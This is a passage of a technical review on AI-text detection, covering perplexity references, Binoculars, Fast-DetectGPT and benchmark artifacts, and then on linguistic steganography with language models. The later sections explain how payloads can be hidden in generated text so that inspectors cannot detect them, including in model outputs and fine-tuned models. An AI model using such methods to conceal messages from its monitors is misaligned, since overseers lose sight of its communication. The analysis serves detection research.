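| Poetry | 29.9, 7.3 | 4.1 | 40.1, 15.4 | 2.6 |

For abstracts and Wikipedia, GPT-2, the smaller model, separates the averages for human and machine text more clearly, because human text is much less expected under it. For news the two models barely differ, and for poetry GPT-Neo does better. This pattern would be expected if familiarity with the human text narrows the gap, but the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training data.

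Medical text may be affected in the same way. Zeng and colleagues suggest that detectors do worst on answers from PubMed, a database of medical research, because the reference models' training data lacks such specialised writing. That is doubtful for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes a large collection of PubMed abstracts. It is at least as plausible that the human answers, which come from published abstracts, resemble the training data too closely.

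Making the reference model resemble a chatbot doesn't remove this error, because fine-tuning on a few thousand responses leaves most of what the model has memorised in place. A store of chatbot text can even make the error worse. Chatbots quote famous passages when users ask for them, so the store contains those passages as examples of machine writing.

A direct check for memorisation is to search for the text. If the reference's training data is public, an index like the one behind infini-gram can find long exact matches, and the detector can leave those stretches out of the score. For models with secret training data, an ordinary web search will find the most widely copied passages. The detector can also use a reference trained before the text was written, which can't have memorised it, although its age may make current topics look unusual. This works for a new student essay but not for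 the older sources the student quotes, so the detector should remove quotations before scoring.

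## Comparing two models instead of trusting one

A text on an unusual subject has high surprisal no matter who wrote it. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara that works as an astronomer, the request makes words like "capybara" and "telescope" easy for the chatbot to predict. A detector normally gets only the story. Without the request, those words look like the unexpected choices of a human writer, so a detector that flags low perplexity doesn't flag the story.

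*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) credits the capybara example to the developers of Binoculars, a detector that uses two models. The paper also measures how a missing prompt affects the detection of summaries written by a Llama 2 chatbot. When GPT-2 XL scored these summaries and 200 human-written news texts without any prompt, its average log-probability had an AUC of 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. When the prompt was included before each summary, the AUC rose to 0.998. That increase is inflated, because the prompt contained the text to be summarised and the human texts were still scored without a prompt. But the AUC of 0.474 shows that a single model can fail completely on an everyday task if it doesn't have the prompt. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.877 without the prompt.

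### The Binoculars score

Binoculars compares how surprising a text is with how surprising it should be, given how hard each next word was to predict. One model $q$ scores the text, and a second model $p$ supplies the expectation. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2024), in *MOSAIC*, write the score as

$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_{i}\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log q(v \mid x_{<i})}.$$

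Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Divided by the number of tokens, the numerator is the text's log-perplexity under $q$ and the denominator is the log of its cross-perplexity. Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's next-token predictions are, on average, under a second model. The usual pair is Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct.

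Suppose the text so far is "She pointed her", and $p$ gives "telescope" and "finger" a probability of 1/2 each. If $q$ gives them 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 2 and 3 bits, so the expected surprisal is 2.5 bits. The actual surprisal is 2 bits if the next word is "telescope" and 10 bits if it is "ukulele", which has a probability of 1/1024 under $q$. The expected surprisal is 2.5 bits in both cases because it depends only on the preceding words.

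Over a whole text, an odd subject raises both parts of the ratio. The following figures are invented:

| Text | Average surprisal (bits) | Perplexity | Log cross-perplexity (bits) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine, interest rates | 3.0 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.86 |
| Human, interest rates | 4.0 | 16 | 3.6 | 1.11 |
| Machine, capybara astronomer | 5.0 | 32 | 5.8 | 0.86 |
| Human, capybara astronomer | 6.5 | 91 | 5.9 | 1.10 |

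A detector that flags any text with a perplexity below 10 misses the machine-written capybara story. Raising the threshold to 33 catches the story but also flags the human report on interest rates. Flagging any text with a ratio below 1 classifies all four texts correctly.

The ratio doesn't remove the surprise of the odd word itself, because nothing before the first "capybara" makes it likely. If the word has a surprisal of 20 bits where the expected surprisal was 4, the extra 16 bits add 0.04 bits per token to a 400-token story but 0.8 to a 20-token caption. This may be partly why Binoculars still did worse without the prompt in the experiment by Taguchi and colleagues.

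Descriptions of the score differ in which model scores the text, and this affects thresholds. In the formula above, $q$ scores both the text and $p$'s predictions, so a long text sampled from $p$ should have a ratio close to 1. Taguchi and colleagues put $p$ in the numerator instead. A text sampled from $p$ then has an expected ratio below 1, because only the denominator includes the divergence between the two models. *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026), which applies the score to hidden messages, also puts the base Falcon model in the numerator. An operator who copies a published threshold should therefore check which model scores the text.

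### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) arrived at nearly the same comparison in *Fast-DetectGPT* while trying to speed up the curvature score. DetectGPT rewrites a passage about a hundred times and runs the reference model on every copy. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the original passage and evaluates alternatives for one token at a time. A sampling model $p$ proposes the alternatives, and a scoring model $q$ gives their probabilities. Because a replacement at one position doesn't change the context for later positions, each model has to process the passage only once. In their timing test, the total fell from about 22 hours to about 4 minutes.

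The score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log q(x) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log q(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when tokens are sampled from $p$. A score of 3 means the passage's log-probability is three standard deviations above the mean. When the source model did the scoring, machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human-written ones around 0.

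Negating $\mu$ and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the denominator of Binoculars, so Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the expected value where Binoculars divides by it. Dubois and colleagues call the two methods equivalent, but they can rank texts differently. Suppose one text averages 2 bits per token against an expected 2.5, and another averages 5 against an expected 5.75. The ratios are 0.80 and 0.87, so Binoculars ranks the first text as more machine-like. The differences are 0.5 and 0.75 bits, so subtraction alone ranks the second as more machine-like. Fast-DetectGPT also divides the difference by $\sigma$, which could change the order again.

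A single model can correct for a difficult topic without a second one, because its own entropy is the surprisal it expects. Bao and colleagues tested this with five source models, each scoring its own text. Average log-probability had an AUC of 0.868, and entropy alone had 0.505, which is close to guessing. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines the two, had 0.989. Entropy works well as a baseline because it shows how much surprisal to expect at each point in the text.

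The two models can differ because they do different jobs. The sampling model has to represent what a competent writer might say next, which favours a strong model. The scoring model only has to give probabilities that separate machine word choices from human ones. In a test on three source models, using the source model for both jobs gave an average AUC of 0.9925. Switching only the sampling model to GPT-J, the largest of the three, raised the average to 0.9945, while switching it to GPT-2 lowered the average to 0.9743. The worst case was Wikipedia-style text from GPT-J, where sampling with GPT-2 lowered the AUC from 0.985 to 0.879.

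When the source was GPT-3, the researchers kept GPT-J as the sampling model and varied the scoring model. Scoring with GPT-2 gave an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.852 for GPT-J. The gap was larger on medical answers, 0.759 to 0.666. This fits the earlier finding by Mireshghallah and colleagues that small models often detect unknown sources better, but here it applies only to the scoring model.

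### Choosing a pair

Bao and colleagues' results suggest that a second model adds little if the first already suits the source, and that a bad choice can do more harm than a good one does good. The tests by Dubois and colleagues show how large the harm can be. They ran Binoculars with different combinations of four Falcon models, using 1,000 human texts and matching machine texts from each of 11 sources. The AUCs for three of the sources were:

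| Source model | Best pair | Average pair | Worst pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.650 |
| GPT-4 | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.293 |
| GPT-2 | 0.935 | 0.616 | 0.207 |

All these models come from one family, and the formula is the same throughout. The best pair was the two 7-billion-parameter models for ChatGPT text and the two 40-billion-parameter models for GPT-4 text. To identify the best pair, a researcher needs labelled text from the source and has to try every pair on it. The average column is closer to what an uninformed choice would give.

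Dubois and colleagues propose using whichever model has the lowest perplexity on human text as the comparison model $p$. This rule requires human samples but no machine-written ones. They tested it on ChatGPT text in five languages, using a version of the score that replaces $q$ with a mixture of models. For Russian, the AUC was 0.915 with TowerBase-13B, a multilingual model, and 0.432 with the chat version of Llama 2. They report that the rule consistently found the best model, but in their results it did not do so for Chinese. Llama-2-7B had the lowest perplexity on human Chinese text, but its AUC was 0.906, compared with 0.975 for TowerBase-13B.

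The rule applies to the model that supplies the expectation, so it doesn't conflict with the advice to score the text with a small model that predicts human writing poorly. A reasonable starting point is therefore a strong comparison model and a scoring model that is no stronger, although nobody has tested this combination systematically on recent chatbots.

The mixture avoids choosing $q$ by giving each model a weight that changes from token to token. With four Llama and Tower models, its AUC on GPT-4 text was 0.955, compared with 0.969 for the best pair from the same group and 0.720 for the average pair. It is therefore slightly less accurate than the best pair, but it greatly reduces the risk of a bad choice. It is also slow, and takes about an hour to score 1,000 texts on one high-end graphics processor. Including the source model in the mixture did not obviously help.

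Both models in a pair must use the same tokenizer. The denominator multiplies the probability of each token under $p$ by its surprisal under $q$, which is impossible if "telescope" is one token for $p$ and three for $q$. Dubois and colleagues could combine Llama 2 with the Tower models but not with Falcon. Tokenizers usually come from a single developer, so the models available for a pair often share much of their training data. This makes the second model less independent than it might appear.

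### A second training history

Statistical theory gives an ideal version of the comparison. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, show that the best possible score for detecting text from a known model is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_{\text{source}}(x)}{P_{\text{human}}(x)},$$

the probability that the source would write the text divided by the probability that a person would. No one can calculate the second quantity, so detectors substitute something else, such as another model's probability for the text, the average probability of altered copies or, in Binoculars, cross-perplexity. These substitutes are not interchangeable. Cross-perplexity doesn't use the second model's probability for the word that the writer actually chose in any special way.

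Koike and colleagues also prove that the same ratio is the best score for membership inference, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. This half of the proof assumes that the model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, which no real model does. Their experiments still support the connection. When they ranked detection and membership methods on both tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7. Binoculars did best on both, although its developers designed it only for detection.

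Like a high curvature score, a low Binoculars score can come from memorised human text. A second model doesn't fix this. Suppose both models have memorised a speech, so they give each correct next word a probability of 0.99 and one wrong word 0.01. The correct words have an average surprisal of 0.0145 bits, but the expected surprisal is 0.081 bits because the wrong word would have a much higher surprisal. The ratio is about 0.18, so the speech looks far more machine-like than the machine texts in the earlier table.

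If only the comparison model has memorised the speech, its predictions fall almost entirely on the correct words. The expected surprisal then nearly matches the actual surprisal, so the ratio is close to 1, and a threshold of 1 would leave the text on the borderline. The scoring model's training data therefore causes the more serious error, but the operator needs to consider both models'.

### Comparing patterns of surprisal

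*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) introduces SurpMark, which uses one scoring model and two collections of example texts, one human-written and one machine-written. The method relies on the order of surprising and predictable tokens, which an average discards. Chen and Khisti found that machine text tends to return to a very predictable token immediately after a surprising one more often than human text does.

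The detector computes the surprisal of every token and sorts the values into about seven levels, from predictable to highly surprising. It then counts how often each level follows every level, including itself, which gives a table of 49 transition rates when there are seven levels. It makes one table each for the human collection, the machine collection and the text being examined. The score is the text's distance from the machine table minus its distance from the human table.

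Suppose a highly predictable token follows a highly surprising one 60% of the time in the machine collection and 45% of the time in the human one. A text with a rate of 58% is closer to the machine collection on this entry. The distance measure combines all the entries and gives more weight to levels that occur often. Chen and Khisti prove that the final score is a log-likelihood ratio if each level in the sequence depends only on the one before. SurpMark therefore also approximates a ratio of machine to human probability, using coarse patterns instead of words.

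The advantage over the two-model scores was largest on the newest source. These AUCs are averages over news, stories and Wikipedia-style text:

| Source model | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | SurpMark, seven levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.711 | 0.683 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.497 | 0.434 | 0.813 |

Binoculars did no better than guessing on text from GPT-5 Chat. Chen and Khisti explain that stronger models produce nearly the same mix of surprising and predictable tokens as people do, but in a different order. If they are right, choosing a better pair of models would help only up to a point, because average surprisal becomes less informative as models improve.

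The comparison gives SurpMark an advantage, however. It had 300 examples of each source's writing for each type of text, while the two-model detectors had none. R-Detect, an earlier method that also uses human and machine examples, had an AUC of 0.678 on GPT-5 Chat, so the examples probably account for part of the gain. The default scoring model was GPT-2 Large, from 2019, and most of the rival methods improved with stronger ones, especially on stories from GPT-5 Chat.

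SurpMark's results changed little with the scoring model. This helps when nobody knows which model to trust, but the user has to choose examples instead. Chen and Khisti tested the effect of using examples from the wrong subject area. On restaurant and shop reviews, the AUC was 0.902 with reviews as examples, 0.883 with stories and 0.855 with scientific abstracts, compared with 0.714 for Fast-DetectGPT. A school could therefore probably use one set of examples for many subjects.

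Even with matching examples, SurpMark caught only 63% of machine-written reviews and 50% of machine-written abstracts at a false positive rate of 5%. It works best on passages of at least 150 tokens, since a short text contains too few transitions to fill the table. It can also misclassify human text that the scoring model was trained on, because the surprisal of such text varies less from token to token.

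### Benchmarks that reward formatting

Researchers choose between reference models, pairs and scores by testing them on collections of human and machine text. The human and machine texts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with authorship. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten sets of scientific documents from six published benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as word length, punctuation and the rate of line breaks, with no information about which words appeared.

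Three of the sets contain abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The researchers scored each method by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the human and machine classes. DeBERTa is a language model that they trained as a classifier on each set:

| Set of abstracts | Surface features | DeBERTa | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.795 | 0.738 | 0.824 |
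| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.769 | 0.702 | 0.786 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.824 | 0.733 | 0.868 |

The surface classifier scored between 0.951 and 0.997, while the best of the three detectors reached 0.868, mainly because the human and machine abstracts were formatted differently. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, at about 76 characters per line, while the chatbots' abstracts were usually longer unbroken blocks. In the SemEval set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine ones, so checking for a double space separated the two classes with 99% accuracy. When the researchers gave both classes the same formatting, the surface classifier's scores on the three sets fell to between 0.729 and 0.752.

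A detector's tokenizer determines whether it can use this shortcut. DeBERTa's tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces. RoBERTa, a similar model whose tokenizer keeps them, scored 0.995 to 0.997 on the same sets after training, so 0.868 is not the limit for detectors in general. But on four benchmarks without the formatting difference, RoBERTa put every document in one class and averaged 0.333. Training on abstracts with uniform formatting raised that average to 0.652.

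Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested three public detectors by giving machine-written abstracts the line breaks and punctuation style of the human ones, without changing a word. This reversed 42% to 58% of the correct decisions by a detector trained on ChatGPT answers, after subtracting the effect of a control edit. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, but that matches the average drop in the detector's machine score.) The average score of a detector trained against paraphrasing barely dropped. The researchers didn't run this test on Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT.

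The same problem could distort a comparison of reference models. Suppose a 250-token human abstract has 16 line breaks, and each adds 10 bits under a model that doesn't expect a break in the middle of a sentence. The breaks raise the average by 0.64 bits per token and make the abstract look more human. A model whose tokenizer discards line breaks would not show this increase. A researcher using this benchmark might therefore prefer the first model, but its advantage would disappear on essays that students paste into a web form without these breaks.

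This casts some doubt on earlier rankings. Özdaş and Osmanoğlu found that LLaMA-3-8B was the best of four references on M4, the benchmark that one of the affected sets comes from. M4 also covers other subjects and languages, so formatting may have had little effect on that result, but a ranking on uniformly formatted text would be more convincing. The order of the two-model scores also varies between tests. Fast-DetectGPT beat Binoculars on all ten scientific sets, but Binoculars was ahead on all three commercial chatbots in Chen and Khisti's tests.

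Before using a benchmark to choose a pair of models, a researcher can score every candidate pair on the original texts, then score them again after giving all the texts the same line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and dashes. If the ranking changes, the original benchmark was partly measuring formatting. A stable ranking is better evidence, but it should still be checked on a second benchmark. Across the ten sets, the surface classifier's score did not predict how badly a trained detector did on other sets.

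## Hidden messages: which texts count as innocent

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous so that an observer doesn't notice there is a message. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. A cover text is an ordinary text with nothing hidden in it, a stego text carries a hidden message, and the payload is that message. In the standard example, two prisoners plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they send. Their plan fails as soon as the warden suspects that a letter contains a hidden message.

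Modern methods usually have a language model write a new text rather than alter an existing one. The hidden message determines some of the choices between plausible next tokens. The result can be perfectly fluent, so an inspector has to decide whether it differs from innocent text, which depends on which texts count as innocent.

### Cachin's criterion

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test of whether a letter hides a message. The cover distribution $P_C$ gives the probability of each text when the sender hides nothing, and $P_S$ gives its probability when the sender hides a message. Cachin measured a scheme's security by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, $D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)$, in bits.

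Cachin calls a scheme perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. No reference model can then help an inspector who has only the text. The perplexity under GPT-2, the Binoculars ratio and the output of a trained classifier are all functions of the text, and applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. A better reference model can only help the inspector use more of the difference that already exists.

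If the divergence $D$ is above zero, it limits how well any test can do. An inspector who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a share $2^{-D}$ of the stego texts, which is 93% when $D$ is 0.1 bits. Divergences add up over independent messages, so after 100 such messages the total is 10 bits and the minimum share missed falls to about one in a thousand. A scheme that is safe for one message may therefore be unsafe for a long correspondence.

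*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a weaker definition from cryptography, in which a scheme is secure if no test that runs in feasible time does noticeably better than guessing. This definition allows for payloads encrypted with a short key, which are not truly random but pass any practical test for randomness.

Both definitions take the cover distribution as given, and Cachin warns that security depends on it. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, is indistinguishable from random bits. It is therefore perfectly hidden if the prisoners normally exchange random bits. This result is mathematically correct, but its assumption is unrealistic because no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

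The cover distribution also depends on circumstances. Cachin's model includes outside information that everyone has, such as the news or the weather. A letter about heavy snow may be common across the whole year's letters but look odd in July. The prompt plays the same role for chatbot text, so an inspector who knows the prompt should compare the answer with innocent answers to that prompt.

### Two gaps

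In *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) distinguish two gaps between human writing and stego text generated by a language model. The first is between human text and the model's normal output, and it exists whether or not anyone hides a message. The second is between the model's normal output and its output when a hidden message steers its choices. They concentrate on the second gap, expecting the first to shrink as language models improve.

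A scheme can close one gap and leave the other open. Suppose two words fit equally well at some point in a text. People choose each half the time, but the model gives the first word a probability of 0.8. Scheme A reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, while scheme B happens to choose each word half the time:

| | Probability of the first word | Divergence from the model (bits) | Divergence from people (bits) |
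| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheme A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Scheme B | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 |

An inspector who takes the model's ordinary output as innocent can detect only B, while one who takes human writing as innocent can detect only A. The example also shows that the gaps don't simply add together, because the distortion from the payload can move a text closer to human writing.

Zhang and colleagues measured both gaps for their own scheme and several older ones. The comparison with Patient-Huffman, an older method that holds back from hiding anything where the distortion would be large, is the most interesting. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate stego texts from human ones, where 50% is guessing:

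| Scheme and type of text | Gap from its own model (bits) | Gap from human text (bits) | Classifier accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 scheme, film reviews | 0.033 | 1.946 | 54.8% |
| Patient-Huffman, film reviews | 0.327 | 0.767 | 58.8% |
| 2021 scheme, news | 0.027 | 0.866 | 54.3% |
| Patient-Huffman, news | 0.256 | 0.441 | 55.9% |
| 2021 scheme, tweets | 0.048 | 1.189 | 49.6% |
| Patient-Huffman, tweets | 0.298 | 0.545 | 52.8% |

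The 2021 scheme is 6 to 10 times closer to its own model, but Patient-Huffman is about twice as close to human text, so the ranking reverses with the reference. The two gap columns can't be meaningfully subtracted because they are on different scales. The first compares next-word probabilities. The second turns each sentence into 100 numbers, assumes that these follow normal distributions and compares the distributions.

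The classifier also compared stego texts with human texts, yet the 2021 scheme was slightly harder for it to detect. The reversal may therefore come from the crude sentence measure rather than a real difference in how human the texts are. The classifier is closer to what an inspector would use, but it had only about 1,800 training examples per run, and the difference on news is small enough to be chance. Patient-Huffman also hid only about 1 bit per word, compared with more than 5 for the 2021 scheme.

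Even the small gap from the model matters in long texts. If the gap of 0.033 bits per word adds up over a 20-word sentence, it totals 0.66 bits, and an inspector with no false positives would miss at least 63% of stego sentences. Over ten sentences that minimum falls to about 1%, but by then the sender has transmitted roughly 1,000 bits. The scheme's proof of security requires dividing the probabilities exactly, which a real vocabulary rarely allows, so Yan and colleagues list it among the schemes that do not quite preserve the model's distribution. Several later schemes preserve it exactly.

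The gap from human text was probably small in these tests because Zhang and colleagues trained their model on the same three collections the human texts came from. They also lowercased everything, removed most punctuation and replaced rare words with a placeholder, which erased many of the differences an inspector might have used.

*A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (Pang, 2024) tested a harder case, using general-purpose models such as Llama 3 and Mistral to imitate film reviews and Shakespeare. Even with schemes that preserve the model's distribution, the texts carrying hidden messages had different word frequencies from the human ones, and standard classifiers could tell them apart. These results count against the expectation that better models would close this gap. The gap probably persists in part because alignment tuning narrows a model's choices.

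### The scoring model and the innocent texts

An inspector who uses perplexity chooses a reference model to compute the scores and a collection of innocent texts to show which scores are normal. These choices are easy to confuse. Two experiments change them separately.

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, scored the same texts with different models. They used 1,000 human film reviews and 1,000 stego texts at each of several payload sizes. When they scored the texts with the model that had written the stego texts, a perplexity threshold could separate most of the stego texts from the human reviews. An inspector usually doesn't have that model, so they also tried a small network trained on 10,000 other human reviews, which separated the groups too. The same network without any training showed no difference between them.

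A reference model can therefore be useful even if the sender used a different one, as long as it has learned what innocent text of the same kind looks like. The researchers then used such a network as the starting point for a classifier, which raised accuracy from 90.3% to 93.0% for one type of scheme on film reviews with 3 bits hidden per word. Tripling the human text used for the initial training, from about 6,000 to 18,000 examples, raised average accuracy on film reviews by only 0.6 percentage points.

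These accuracies don't show how well the classifier detects payloads. People wrote all the innocent texts and a model wrote all the stego texts, so the classifier could have scored well by recognising machine writing. The experiment needed a third group of texts, written by the same model with nothing hidden in them.

*HiTMS* (2026) used texts of this kind as its innocent examples. For every model and collection of prompts, the researchers generated answers without a payload from the same prompts that had produced the stego texts. They trained classifiers on 11,840 innocent texts and 11,840 stego texts, balanced so that neither the model nor the prompts revealed which texts were stego. All five classifiers, each a different pretrained language model, failed to detect the payloads. The researchers attribute this to a lack of detectable traces in the text, since larger classifiers did no better.

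The results from Pang and *HiTMS* are compatible. For a scheme that exactly preserves its model's distribution, the answer depends on the innocent texts as follows:

| Innocent texts | What the inspector can detect |
| --- | --- |
| Output of the same model, with the same prompts and settings | Nothing |
| Output of a different model | That a different model wrote the text |
| Human writing | That a machine wrote the text |

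In the last two cases, the inspector would flag the text just as often if it had no hidden message. Suppose that of 10,000 posts on a forum, 3,000 are innocent chatbot text and one is chatbot text that hides a message. A detector that perfectly separates human from machine writing would flag all 3,001 to catch that one. If the forum bans chatbots, those flags may still be useful, since the sender would lose the account even if nobody found the message.

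People who design schemes for hiding messages in text and people who build detectors tend to define innocent text differently. According to Yan and colleagues, designers commonly define the cover distribution as the language model itself, while researchers usually test detectors on film reviews, tweets and news articles written by people. A designer can therefore correctly prove that a scheme's output is undetectable among the model's own text, even though a detector can distinguish it from human writing. The survey lists unrealistic security evaluations among the field's open problems.

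Which texts count as innocent depends on who normally writes in the channel. For a company's chatbot, innocent text is what the chatbot writes without a hidden message, given the same prompt and sampling settings. For a forum of human reviewers, innocent text is human reviews. If both people and chatbots write on the forum, the reference needs a mixture of their texts. For some kinds of text, such as a model's chain of thought, there is no agreed set of innocent examples.

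### Does a payload make a text more complex?

Shportko proposes a way to detect payloads that would not need a cover distribution. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

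The theorem concerns an original cover text $M_1$, a payload $P$ and a stego text $M_2$ with the same meaning as the original. It states that

$$K(M_2) \ge K(M_1) + K(P) - O(\log n),$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and $n$ is the combined length of the two texts. The last term is an error that grows only with the logarithm of the length. If the theorem were true, every sizeable payload would make the text more complex, however skilfully the sender hid it.

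The proof has a serious problem. Shportko defines two texts as having the same meaning if there is a description $S$ from which a fixed amount of extra information is enough to reproduce either text exactly. The receiver can also extract the payload from the stego text with a fixed program. Combining these steps gives

$$K(P \mid S) \le K(P \mid M_2) + K(M_2 \mid S) + O(1) = O(1).$$

Anyone who has the description of the shared meaning can therefore obtain the payload with a constant number of additional bits. But a later step in the proof assumes that the payload is independent of that meaning, which requires $K(P \mid S)$ to be about as large as $K(P)$. Both can be true only if $K(P)$ is bounded by a constant, and the theorem then predicts no increase beyond its error term.

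Another step uses the definition backwards. It relies on the claim that if $S$ is enough to reproduce the stego text, the stego text is enough to reproduce $S$. This does not follow, just as one recipe is not enough to reproduce the cookbook it came from.

A narrower version of the theorem holds. If the receiver can recover both the payload and the exact original text from the stego text, and the payload is independent of the original, then the stego text must contain the information in both. But most schemes don't let the receiver recover the original, and schemes that generate a new text have no original to recover.

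The general claim fails because innocent texts already contain arbitrary choices. Suppose a writer could phrase a letter in $2^{100}$ equally natural ways and normally picks one at random. A sender can use a random-looking 100-bit payload to choose the phrasing. The meaning, the distribution of possible letters and their average complexity all stay the same, because the payload replaces existing randomness. Cachin gives a similar example with a set of images that look identical to a viewer.

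*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) studies sources whose next symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. It proves that some schemes can hide messages in these sources without changing the distribution of texts, and that the number of hidden bits approaches the entropy of the source as the texts get longer. A large payload therefore doesn't have to leave a trace in the text. This doesn't directly contradict Shportko's theorem, because the schemes don't preserve the meaning of a particular text.

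### Perplexity as a stand-in for complexity

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so Shportko uses perplexity as a substitute. A file compressor gives an upper limit on complexity, because the compressed file and the decompression program together reproduce the text. A language model can also serve as a compressor, and the text's total surprisal is then its compressed length. If a payload makes a text more complex, its surprisal under a good model should also rise.

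The upper limit has to include the size of the decompression program. For Falcon-7B, that program includes billions of parameters, far more information than a paragraph contains. The limit is valid but almost useless for estimating the complexity of a short text.

Shportko's formal link between the two quantities therefore assumes that the model's surprisal per token is close to the complexity per token for every text. This can't be true in general. A thousand digits of pi, starting from the millionth, have low complexity because a short program computes them, but a language model would assign high surprisal to nearly every digit. Shportko acknowledges that this is the strongest assumption and argues that it becomes more realistic as models improve.

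For the experiment, a Claude model rewrote passages of one to six sentences from a science-fiction novel so that the wording of each sentence signalled one of eight values, or 3 bits. There were 300 passages. A second model call recovered the value correctly for 95.7% of sentences. The test used the Binoculars score and compared each encoded passage with a paraphrased version:

| Text | Mean score | Standard deviation | Highest score |
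| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded | 1.649 | 1.230 | 14.649 |
| Paraphrased | 1.338 | 0.728 | 5.595 |

A paired test gave $t = 5.11$, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But $t$ grows with the number of pairs. With 300 pairs, the standardised effect is $5.11/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.3, which is small. The score fell after paraphrasing in 63.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

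An inspector also has only one text, not a pair. The experiment found a difference between groups, but if the scores in each group were normally distributed with these means and standard deviations, the AUC would be about 0.59. That figure is rough because the real scores are skewed, but it is far below what a usable detector would need.

The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the baseline consisted of paraphrases of the encoded passages rather than the original cover text. The second model could still recover the right value for 54.8% of sentences, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the baseline still contained much of the payload. A chatbot's paraphrase may also replace unusual words with ordinary ones, which would lower the score of almost any text. A better control would have the same model rewrite the original passages without a payload.

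The difference also seems too large for the payload to have caused most of it. Under Shportko's formula, the expected change is the added complexity divided by the number of tokens and by the log cross-perplexity. For a 25-token sentence with a log cross-perplexity of 3.5 bits, a 3-bit payload should raise the score by about 0.03. The observed difference was 0.31, about nine times as large. A likelier cause is that the encoding forced odd words into the sentences.

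The payloads were also too small to test the theorem. A six-sentence passage carried 18 bits, and the error term is an unknown constant times a logarithm that is about 13 for two texts of that length. Shportko cites an earlier result in which messages spelled out by initial letters raised the Binoculars score by more than two standard deviations. This fits the simpler explanation that some encodings make the wording much stranger than others.

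### When the model itself has changed

Comparing distributions is harder when an attacker has fine-tuned the model to leak information. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) considers an organisation that runs such a model on private documents and publishes its output. An inspector could compare the suspect model with the original, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities. A difference is therefore evidence of a hidden message only if it is larger than legitimate fine-tuning would produce.

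Westphal and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to be larger. Suppose each token has to signal one of $n$ equally likely values, so that it carries $\log_2 n$ bits. They prove that the perplexity of the altered model, measured on the tokens that the original model considers most likely, satisfies

$$\mathrm{PPL} \ge 2^{(n-1)/n}.$$

The original model's top token signals the required value with probability $1/n$. When it does, the altered model can give that token a probability of 1, so its surprisal is zero. Otherwise, the altered model must make some other token at least as likely, so the original's top token has a probability of at most 1/2 and a surprisal of at least 1 bit. The lowest possible average surprisal is therefore $(n-1)/n$ bits, which gives a perplexity of $2^{(n-1)/n}$. This lower bound is about 1.41 for 1 bit per token and just under 2 for 10 bits, so even a very large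 payload need not raise this perplexity above 2.

This result is correct, but an inspector would normally measure perplexity in the other direction, by having the original model score the altered model's text. Westphal and colleagues do this in their own experiments. Their bound doesn't apply there, and a much less favourable one does. A token that signals one of 1,024 equally likely values must come from a distribution with at least 10 bits of entropy. Under any reference model, expected surprisal is at least the writer's entropy, so the perplexity under the original model must be at least 1,024, which would be easy to notice in ordinary prose.

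The experiments used 1 bit per token, for which the same argument gives a minimum perplexity of only 2. Normal text often exceeds that, so the claim that a payload can stay within the normal range is plausible for small payloads but not for the large ones in the theoretical argument.

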